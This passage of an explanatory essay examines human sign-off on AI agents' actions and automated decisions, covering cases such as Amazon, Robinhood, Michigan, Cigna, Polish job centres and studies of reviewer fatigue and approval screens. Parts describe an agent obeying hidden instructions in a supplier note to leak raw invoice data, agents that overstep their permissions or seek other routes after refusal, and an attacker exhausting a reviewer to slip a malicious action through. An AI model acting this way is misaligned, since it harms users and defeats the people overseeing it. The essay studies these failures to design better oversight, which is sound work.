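Commercial pressure can also favor adding sign-off. In March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted code changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the report and Amazon's denial that it had this requirement. Amazon also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false.

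Other accounts make it likely that Amazon tightened its reviews in some form. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, during which each change needed two reviews. Such a rule would apply whether or not an engineer had used AI, so it would not contradict Amazon's denial.

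Amazon has confirmed that it introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" after an earlier interruption to one of its cloud services. Press reports had linked the interruption to Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, but Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions and said the same thing could have happened without AI.

The widely repeated story of senior sign-off for AI-assisted code at Amazon is unconfirmed, but the company did add human review after at least one failure. That was a reversal by a company with strong reasons to move fast. However, the review covers only access to live systems, not each command an agent proposes, and the reported two-review rule was to last only 90 days.

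More review might not have prevented the one March incident that Amazon linked to AI tools. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A person was already making and carrying out the decision, as in an advisory-only system. Amazon also said its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have, a problem that an automatic limit could address. By June, the company's top security engineer was arguing that human review breaks down because people are inconsistent, according to *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026).

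### Agents that trade for small investors

In retail trading, approval can be left to the customer's choice. On 27 May 2026, Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to place orders (Robinhood, 2026). The agents would show customers a preview of an order "when appropriate". Customers could choose to approve each purchase on an accompanying credit card.

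Approval of trades was therefore optional. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. A later product page, *Put institutional power to work*, promises a review of each trade before the agent places it, with approvals turned on by default. Robinhood thus seems to have moved towards approval after the launch, though customers can switch the default off. The same page advertises "agent loops", coming soon, that would trade continuously or on a schedule. Customers who want an agent to trade while they sleep will have to switch approvals off or find many requests waiting when they wake.

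Finder reports that about 200,000 customers have opened these accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion, or about $8,000 per customer. According to The Information, Robinhood charges no commission on shares and earns money when it sends customers' orders to trading firms and exchanges. More trades by agents could therefore bring in more revenue, which gives the company a reason to make approval quick.

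Robinhood's terms leave the customer with all the risk of an agent's orders, whether or not the customer approves them. This is harsh on customers who misunderstand the product, but it means the person who can turn off the approval gate also bears the loss. The dedicated account is also an automatic limit, because an agent can use only the money the customer has put there. At launch, when agents could only buy and sell shares, a customer who deposited $500 could lose at most about $500.

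US regulators do not require approval of each order. FINRA warns in its 2026 oversight report that agents might act without human approval or go beyond what users intended, according to The Decoder. It advises brokers to track what agents do and work out where human oversight is needed.

### What could keep a gate in place

Liability can make a slow gate worth keeping. Suppose an approver costs $60 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each action, so each approval costs 50 cents. One action in 10,000 would cause $100,000 of harm, and the approver catches a tenth of these. Each approval then prevents $1 of harm on average. A company that pays for all the harm saves money by keeping the approver, while a company that pays for only a tenth of it has a net loss of 40 cents per approval, even though its approver is equally effective.

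An insurer could have a similar influence by refusing to cover certain actions taken without approval, or by charging more to cover them. But it would need to check how well the approvers perform, because a discount for merely having an approver would, like the autodialer rule, reward clicking without review.

Customers can also resist removing sign-off. Before Anthropic introduced auto mode, Nuro's engineers hated the approval prompts, but the company thought skipping them was too dangerous, for security and legal reasons. One engineer built a substitute that approved the routine 90% of actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person. After auto mode arrived, he still reviewed by hand the comments that Claude wrote on colleagues' code. An engineer at the software company Gusto checked each action on live systems himself and told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you’re still responsible for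 what happens." A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they are not a representative sample. But all three kept approval for a few actions that could embarrass them or harm someone else, where Amdahl's law predicts the least pressure to remove it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

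Better design can also make approval take less work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user reviews them together, and requires separate approval before the agent reads something sensitive, such as a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, it required less user involvement, and agents completed 99% of the tasks with or without it. Even with fewer interruptions, people may not read the final list of changes carefully.

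Rules that bind every competitor address Gwern's argument most directly, because no firm can gain an advantage by dropping the check first. Under the US Market Access Rule, for example, no broker could lawfully gain speed by skipping its checks. But that rule protects automatic limits, so it shows that regulation can preserve a check that takes time. It does not show whether regulation can preserve a person's attention, which is much harder to inspect.

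To show that companies can resist this pressure, evidence would have to come from a competitive market where approval slows the work and companies could gain by weakening it. Over several years, as the software got faster, approvers would have to keep catching about the same share of planted errors, and the time they spent on each request should not collapse. Companies with working gates should also not lose their customers to companies without them. Counting the firms that still employ approvers would not be enough, since firms can keep approvers in name only, as LiveVox's customers did with their clickers.

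From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric match before an organisation acts on it, unless an exemption applies. Inspectors could test whether this check works by inserting known false matches and recording how many both reviewers accept. They could repeat the test each year as the number of matches grows.

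## Sign-off in decisions about people: error and responsibility

When an official approves a false fraud accusation or a company doctor signs a wrong refusal, the person accused or refused bears most of the harm. Agencies sometimes reopen such decisions and count how many were wrong, as Michigan did with its unemployment-fraud cases. These counts are better evidence about sign-off than a list of trading losses.

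### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's fraud-detection program decided some cases alone and referred others to an investigator. The agency later re-examined all 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

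| | Findings re-examined | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% error rate often quoted for the automatic cases comes from an earlier review, described in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), that covered only some of them.

Findings that involved staff were wrong much less often, at 44% rather than 85%, but the agency still reversed about 9,900 of them. The program probably referred a different kind of case to the investigators, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure what they caught.

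The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report, gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases that involved staff. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging spreads the wages into $500 a week, so the person seems to have hidden eight weeks of earnings. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. An investigator who carefully checked the arithmetic would have confirmed the accusation, because the mistake was in the agency's rule.

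In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% it considered information that had arrived after the original decision. Only 5% involved no overpayment at all, which a closer look at the file might have revealed. Slower, more attentive sign-off would therefore probably have prevented few of these errors. The investigators needed to hear from the person accused and have the authority to question the rule.

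### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

The US health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which checks each billed treatment against the diagnoses for which Cigna covers it. In 2023 ProPublica reported, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that Cigna's doctors rejected mismatched claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

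Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

If the documents are accurate, the doctors can't have used medical judgment on each claim. That doesn't show how many denials were wrong, since many of the claims may have fallen outside Cigna's policy.

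Insurance rules in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. According to former executives, a full review could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay a small claim than to refuse it. The cost of review had protected patients even when no doctor looked at their claims, and batch signing removed that protection. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial.

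The promise of a doctor's review gave patients grounds to sue Cigna. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let some of them pursue claims that the company had breached its duty to members of its health plans. According to Mondaq's *Federal court refuses to dismiss challenge*, the judge relied on the plans' terms, which said that a "medical director" would decide what was medically necessary. Courthouse News reports that a claim of unfair competition also survived.

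Judges generally assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California also found, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), that three of the six plaintiffs had never had a claim go through PxDx. Cigna had submitted evidence that every PxDx denial came with a particular letter, which those three had not received. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows that in August 2026 the two remaining plaintiffs and Cigna were still asking for more time to prepare the case.

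### Poland: 0.58% of classifications changed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups by their supposed "employment potential". About a third of them went into the lowest group, which shut them out of most job programmes. A counsellor interviewed each person, entered the answers and could then change the program's result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a result at least once, but that counsellors changed only 0.58% of all classifications.

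Counsellors had little time to disagree with a result, as the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes. To change one, they also had to type a justification, and an on-screen warning told them that the system recorded every change. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

Still, counsellors had more influence than the 0.58% suggests, because they chose how to enter each answer and could get the result they wanted without overriding the program. The program offered 22 standard obstacles to finding work, and homelessness wasn't one of them. One counsellor entered "too much competition" when a person's main problem was having no address. Counsellors also described making sure a homeless person ended up in the lowest group whatever the score. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from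 the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that others adjusted the profile to suit the applicant.

An override rate can't measure how carefully people judged, even when it captures everything staff do, and neither can the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts. The EDPS cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, whether from agreement or habit. Poland's 0.58% override rate would be excellent if the program misclassified about six people in every 1,000 and counsellors corrected exactly those six, but very poor if it misclassified 200. Sele and Chugunova's experiment showed that frequent overrides don't prove good oversight either.

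To interpret an override rate, someone has to work out the right decision independently in a sample of cases, including cases where staff accepted the software's answer. Michigan could do this because it was checking whether people had already committed fraud. "Employment potential" is harder to check. If a job centre refuses someone training and the person stays unemployed, the low classification looks correct, even if the training would have led to a job.

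Other institutions eventually challenged the system, which the counsellors could seldom do. Poland's audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, partly because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the lowest group. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that legislation should have specified which data the program used, and the government decided to scrap the program.

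### Applicants whose answers nobody reads

A person can review some cases carefully and neglect others in the same batch. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, found this pattern in the use of automated recruitment tools. Most employers told it that the tools only supported their hiring managers, who looked at candidates' scores and chose whom to take forward. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

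In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejections of red candidates solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

This habit also hides the tool's mistakes. Suppose the tool gives 100 of 200 applicants a red score, and ten of those would have been good hires. A weak candidate with a green score will probably do badly at interview, so the manager learns that the tool was wrong. The ten good candidates with red scores are never interviewed, so the manager has no reason to doubt their scores. If the manager reads the green applications closely and rejects half of them, the employer's records may even suggest vigorous human oversight.

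The ICO doesn't say how many employers or managers behaved this way, so its findings show only that the problem exists. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

### When the law counts a person as involved

Those red candidates' legal rights depend partly on whether a human made the decision about them. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that the article works as a general ban on such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them. When the decision is based on a contract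 or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

An organisation can avoid the ban by having a person review each decision first. Under EU regulators' guidelines, this review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers other relevant information as well as the software's output. But an organisation that wrongly believes its reviewers meet this standard may not tell people that software was involved, and people who don't know about the software can hardly challenge its use. Levitina recommends always telling people about the software and how much a human contributed. She also notes that the GDPR sets no quality standard for the reviewers.

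In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice made the ban harder to avoid. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in protection, because the lender usually can't explain a score that another company calculated.

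A final human decision therefore may not take the score outside Article 22. The meaning of "strongly" in the ruling is open to argument, and a high rate of agreement with the score can't settle it, for the same reason that Viogén's 95% can't. A court would also need to know what the lender's staff read, how long they took and whether they could realistically have decided otherwise.

The UK has since written the test into its own version of the law. Article 22A says that a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Experts who helped design the scoring model don't count, because they did their work before anyone applied. Under this test, release approval can't substitute for individual review, however careful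 it is.

UK employers can either give every candidate meaningful human involvement or accept that the decision is automated and provide the required legal safeguards. If a manager signs off on a rejection after only a glance, the candidate gets no careful review. The candidate may not get the safeguards either, if the employer treats the sign-off as a human decision. A candidate who gets neither would have been better off if the employer had openly let the software decide.

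### What an organisation could show

The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, argued in its 2025 briefing that organisations too readily assume oversight works. In 2026 it turned its advice into the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a list of controls that an institution can check one by one. The checklist is a self-assessment tool, so completing it doesn't prove compliance with the law.

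Several of its controls address failures in the cases above. Institutions should set a maximum workload for each shift. Cigna's 1.2-second reviews and Poland's five-minute interviews give no sign that anyone had set such a limit with care. Institutions should also measure how many errors reviewers detect, as well as how often they override the system. They should audit a sample of decisions, for example 10%, that includes both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. Such a sample would have to include some of the red candidates. When a decision has legal effects or greatly affects someone's rights, more than one person should oversee the case independently.

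The EDPS also says that an organisation shouldn't use a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful results. By that standard, Michigan should have withdrawn its program or changed its rule about averaging wages, even if its investigators had caught most of the false accusations.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. The name refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as Elish puts it in a passage the EDPS quotes. The captain of the destroyer *McCain* and the Detroit detective who followed a false facial recognition match are at least partial examples.

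Fear of blame can also affect decisions before anything goes wrong. Polish counsellors had to justify in writing any change to the program's classification, but not a decision to accept it. If a change turned out badly, the counsellor could be identified from the record as the person who made it, whereas a counsellor who accepted a classification that turned out badly had only followed the program. This makes accepting the program's classification the safest choice for the counsellor.

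Managers can add to the pressure. Each month Cigna gave its doctors a scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. Employees were supposed to check its automated debt notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume. An employee who signs unread notices bears some responsibility, but the managers who set the targets had far more control over how many false debts went out.

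Even if Elish is right, some operators deserve blame. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US investigators blamed her inattention and also criticised Uber for doing too little to make sure its drivers watched the road. The blame also doesn't always fall on the person who signed. ProPublica named several of the Cigna doctors, but the patients sued the company.

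To make refusal safer, the checklist says staff should have the power to stop the whole system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a widespread fault. It also says an organisation should look for the underlying causes of a failure before blaming anyone.

### Approval before a decision and appeal after it

A defender of signatures could accept most of this and reply that they have uses besides catching errors. A named decision-maker gives the person affected someone to question, and an appeal, which works differently from approval, can correct what the first reviewer missed.

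| | Approval before the decision | Review after a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Cases covered | Every case sent to the approver | Only cases in which someone complains |
| Information | Usually the file that the software used | The file and whatever the person affected adds |
| Harm in the meantime | Delay | The refusal or penalty may already have taken effect |
| Common weakness | Too many cases and too little time | People don't know they can appeal, or give up |

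Nick van Terheyden's case shows that an independent appeal can reverse a refusal that an insurer's own doctors approved. In 2021 his doctor ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay, in a letter signed by one of its doctors, who had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was how his doctor had discovered the deficiency. He then appealed to an independent reviewer, who read his medical record and found the test justified seven months after it was done, and Cigna paid.

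The name on the first letter gave Van Terheyden a decision to challenge, but he won because the final reviewer was independent of Cigna and looked at the evidence. Being a doctor probably helped him persist. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If 5% of 1,000 wrongly denied patients appealed and all of them won, appeals would correct 50 denials. An approver as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, would have stopped 136 of the 1,000.

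Few people appealed in Michigan either. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total, and the agency later reversed roughly 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. A lack of appeals therefore doesn't show that an organisation's decisions are right. When people did get a hearing, they often brought facts the agency had never seen. Over one 12-month period, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency decisions that reached them, across all types of dispute.

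A sign-off requirement can be worth having even if reviewers catch few errors, provided it gives people someone who can change the outcome and they know how to reach that person. The Polish system met neither condition, because unemployed people had no right to appeal their classification and some didn't know they had been classified.

An organisation can also reopen cases without waiting for complaints, as Michigan did. The state finished its review in August 2017, nearly four years after the earliest decisions, and owed people more than $20.8 million in refunds. Regular sampling could find such errors sooner. The EDPS warns that sampling leaves mistakes in the unsampled cases. But if a sample reveals a faulty rule, such as averaging wages over a quarter, the agency can reopen every case in which it used that rule.

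## When approval is worth its cost, and designs that improve it

An approver who misses most harmful actions can still be worth employing if each of those actions would do enough damage. An excellent approver can be a waste of money if almost nothing needs stopping. A gate prevents more harm than it costs when:

p × c × H > R + (1 − p) × f × W

- *p* is the base rate, the share of reviewed actions that are harmful.
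- *c* is the catch rate, the share of those harmful actions that the approver stops.
- *H* is the average harm avoided each time the approver stops one.
- *R* is the cost of reviewing one action, including the approver's time and any loss from the delay.
- *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that the approver refuses.
- *W* is the average cost of a wrong refusal, such as a lost sale or an hour spent redoing work.

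The left side is the harm an average review prevents, and the right side is what that review costs. *H* includes only harm that would have happened without the review.

Suppose a company's AI agents propose 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. The reviewer catches 13.6% of the harmful actions, like the testers in Anthropic's trial. Alternatively, software could pick out 200 actions, including nine of the harmful ones, for a reviewer who catches 60%. Either way, the reviewer costs $60 an hour and wrongly refuses 2% of harmless actions, at a cost of $5 each. (Apart from the 13.6%, these numbers are purely illustrative.)

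| | Review everything | Review selected actions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | 10,000 | 200 |
| Harmful actions among them | 10 | 9 |
| Base rate | 0.1% | 4.5% |
| Review time | 83 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Harmful actions stopped | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Harm per action at which the gate breaks even | About $4,400 | About $22 |

Most of the saving comes from selecting which actions to review. If the person reviewing the 200 actions also caught only 13.6% of the harmful ones, they would stop 1.2 a day in a fiftieth of the time, and the gate would break even at about $97.

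The result depends heavily on how well the software selects actions for review. Claude Code's classifier missed 70% of the unsafe actions it examined in a test on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests. If the company's software missed the same share, only three harmful actions would reach the reviewer, who would stop 1.8 of them.

A gate can also save more money than it costs and still be inadequate. Even the better reviewer lets through 4.6 harmful actions a day. If any of them could erase the company's customer records, the company needs a stronger safeguard.

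### Why a second approver may add little

If two checks each miss 20% of harmful actions and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of those actions get past both. But suppose half of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as a misleading screen. Out of 100 harmful actions, both checks then miss the same ten. Each misses another ten for unrelated reasons, and they have about one of these in common, so about 11 get past both. The second check then stops nine of the 20 harmful actions that got past the first, instead of 16, and takes just as long.

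Even a person and a piece of software can miss the same things. In Anthropic's trial, the testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses, but the second check was independent for only 36 (1%). For another 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, which the researchers call a "primed" check.

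Double-checking was not significantly linked to fewer errors where the policy required it. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

When nurses could choose whether to double-check a dose, they checked 26% of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. They may have taken more care over checks they had chosen to make, or the doses may have differed in other ways. Only 36 of the mandatory checks in the study were independent, too few to show how much independence would have helped.

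*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, suggests why a rule like this produces so few independent checks. Two nurses had to sign for each dose, but staff who were short of time could satisfy the rule with a primed check. The researchers called the process "performative at best". One nurse saw no point in repeating the full check for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts. A manager can easily confirm that a form has two signatures, but not that two people checked the dose independently.

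### How many requests a reviewer can handle

An approver's catch rate may also depend on how many requests the company sends them. Turan (2026) explores this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with a simulated reviewer and a "guard", software that decides which of an AI agent's actions to allow and which to escalate to a person.

The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a fixed number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, reliability drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches that floor at the 65th review.

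A harmful action can get through because the guard allows it without human review or because a tired reviewer approves it. Escalating more actions makes the first failure less likely and the second more likely, so the safest policy escalates some actions but not all.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Harmful actions that get through at that share | Harmful actions that get through when the guard escalates everything |
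|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The reviewer in this table is a formula. Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows directly from it. The guard's performance, however, was measured on 125 actions that Turan had labelled as safe, needing approval or dangerous enough to block. Fixed rules and a language model scored the risk of each action. Turan set a penalty of 1 for a needless escalation, 5 for missing an action that needed approval, and 50 for missing one that needed blocking. With those penalties and no allowance for fatigue, the guard did best by escalating almost everything.

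Turan also compared how three AI personas with different attitudes to risk classified the same actions. They agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because no people took part in this comparison, the figure doesn't show how much human reviewers would disagree.

The best escalation rates don't apply to ordinary work, because two-thirds of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking, while an agent doing routine tasks might propose one harmful action in 1,000. Turan's reviewer starts at 100%, but real reviewers may start far lower, as Anthropic's testers did, so shortening the queue would probably help them less than it does in the model.

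The model is still useful for checking a staffing plan. Suppose one person with a capacity of 50 reviewed all 200 selected actions in the earlier example without a break. Their average reliability would be about 48%, and they would stop 4.3 of the nine harmful actions instead of 5.4. Sharing the queue among four people would avoid the decline.

An attacker could also exhaust a reviewer deliberately. Turan simulated an attacker who hides a malicious action behind many harmless ones, and a reviewer with a capacity of 25. When the guard escalated 88% of harmless actions, 50 of them gave the attacker a 40% chance of getting the malicious action approved. When it escalated 26%, the attacker needed about 100 to have any chance. False alarms therefore waste time and also use up attention that the reviewer may need later.

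### Approving a plan instead of each command

An agent that needs 50 commands to finish a task can ask for approval 50 times, or it can present a plan and ask once. A single request takes less of the user's time and may get more of their attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, lists the coding agent Devin among the systems that use plan approval.

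Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans contained errors. If two plans in 100 were harmful and users rejected 39 for being too complicated, both harmful plans could be among the 61 they accepted.

A good plan can also go wrong after the user approves it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Partway through, the agent reads a supplier's note containing hidden instructions and copies the raw invoice data into the auditor's file. It then proposes to send the file to the auditor, as planned.

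Agents also overstep without an attacker. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described agents that did more than asked while staying within their permissions. The study also notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a user refuses permission. A plan is therefore a better safeguard if it lists what the agent must leave alone and software enforces those limits. Stating the limits also helped the permission checkers in Yang and colleagues' tests.

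For a long task, the agent can also stop for confirmation partway through. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculate when it should stop by weighing the time each check takes against the time needed to find a mistake and redo the work. In their experiment with 48 people, checking at these points cut completion time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it.

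That experiment measured time saved but did not measure harm prevented. The calculation also assumes that people can redo the work after a mistake, so it gives no extra protection to payments or deletions that nobody can reverse. Those steps need their own approval regardless of the timetable.

### Showing consequences instead of commands

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a more informative screen would help people refuse actions like sending the auditor's file. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each person decided on 12 proposed actions, half of which were harmful.

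The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added details such as the exact file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them to state the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice data and would go to the auditor.

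| Screen | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| Statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Connecting those facts may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, people's approval rate for harmful actions was 7.9 percentage points lower with the fourth screen, which connected the facts, than with the third, with an uncertainty interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the harm depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful actions with each of these two screens.

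The better screens also took longer and led people to refuse more harmless actions. If the company with 10,000 daily actions replaced the first screen with the fourth, it would stop about three more harmful actions a day, but it would need another 47 hours of review and would block about 580 more harmless actions. If it used the fourth screen only for the 200 selected actions, it would stop nearly as many extra harmful actions, with about one more hour of review and 11 more harmless actions blocked.

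This calculation assumes that people would behave as they did in the experiment, where half of the actions were harmful. Reviewers who rarely see harmful actions would probably approve a larger share of them.

A statement of consequences is also only as accurate as the software that writes it. Hossain and colleagues used a monitor that tracked where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, it identified 107 of 120 violations, and a reviewer would see no warning about the other 13. A confident but wrong statement might mislead people more than a bare command would, though the researchers say this still needs testing.

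The monitor could also block actions by itself. With blocking turned on, the number of attacks in which one agent carried out unauthorised actions fell from 52 to six out of 120, and the number of harmless tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. Software that can recognise a violation well enough to describe it may not need a person to stop the action. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases that the monitor lacks the evidence to decide.

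*Let the Agent Do It?* proposes the simpler addition of showing users whether they could undo the action. A busy user could then see which requests deserve the most time, although this information wouldn't reveal a mistake.

### Information that doesn't come from the agent

An approver who sees only the agent's account of its work will struggle to find a mistake in that account. Access to other evidence may not be enough either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. Those who missed the defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would reveal the problem, or misread the evidence they had.

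*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A company that measured only speed and user satisfaction would have considered the screen a success.

A more promising approach is to make the approver work out the right answer before seeing the proposed one. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, recommends that the second nurse check the dose against the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. Someone approving a payment could read the invoice and enter the amount due, and the software would compare it with the amount about to leave the bank. That comparison would have exposed Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment.

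This method fails if both figures depend on the same faulty data, as two of the Citigroup trader's checks did. It can also be slow. If each of the 200 selected actions took 6.4 minutes to review, like the nurses' double-checks, the reviews would take 21 hours instead of 1.7. Even if the reviewer then caught 90% of the harmful actions, the gate would break even only if each harmful action cost about $160, instead of $22. The gate would still be worthwhile for large payments, but not for routine file edits.

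### Escalating only some actions

A company can escalate the actions that could do the most damage or those most likely to be harmful. The first method increases *H*. A rule requiring approval for payments above £100,000 is easy to write and doesn't depend on software recognising a mistake. But nearly all of those payments may be correct, so approvers can still get used to saying yes. The rule also misses small actions that add up, such as 1,000 wrong refunds of £200.

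Selecting actions that look suspicious increases *p* and may also help the reviewer pay attention. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that airport X-ray screeners detect fewer threats when threats are rare. A reviewer would therefore plausibly do better with a base rate of 4.5% than with 0.1%, though not necessarily as well as the 60% in the worked example.

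Systems with nearly equal accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The second was probably better at indicating which answers were doubtful.

Anthropic already uses very selective review to monitor its own agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's software flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week. People review about 50 after further automatic filtering and summarising. Anthropic said it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". Even careful reviewers cannot catch a serious problem if the software filters it out.

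This monitoring happens after the agent acts, so the agent can keep working while its record waits for review. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours.

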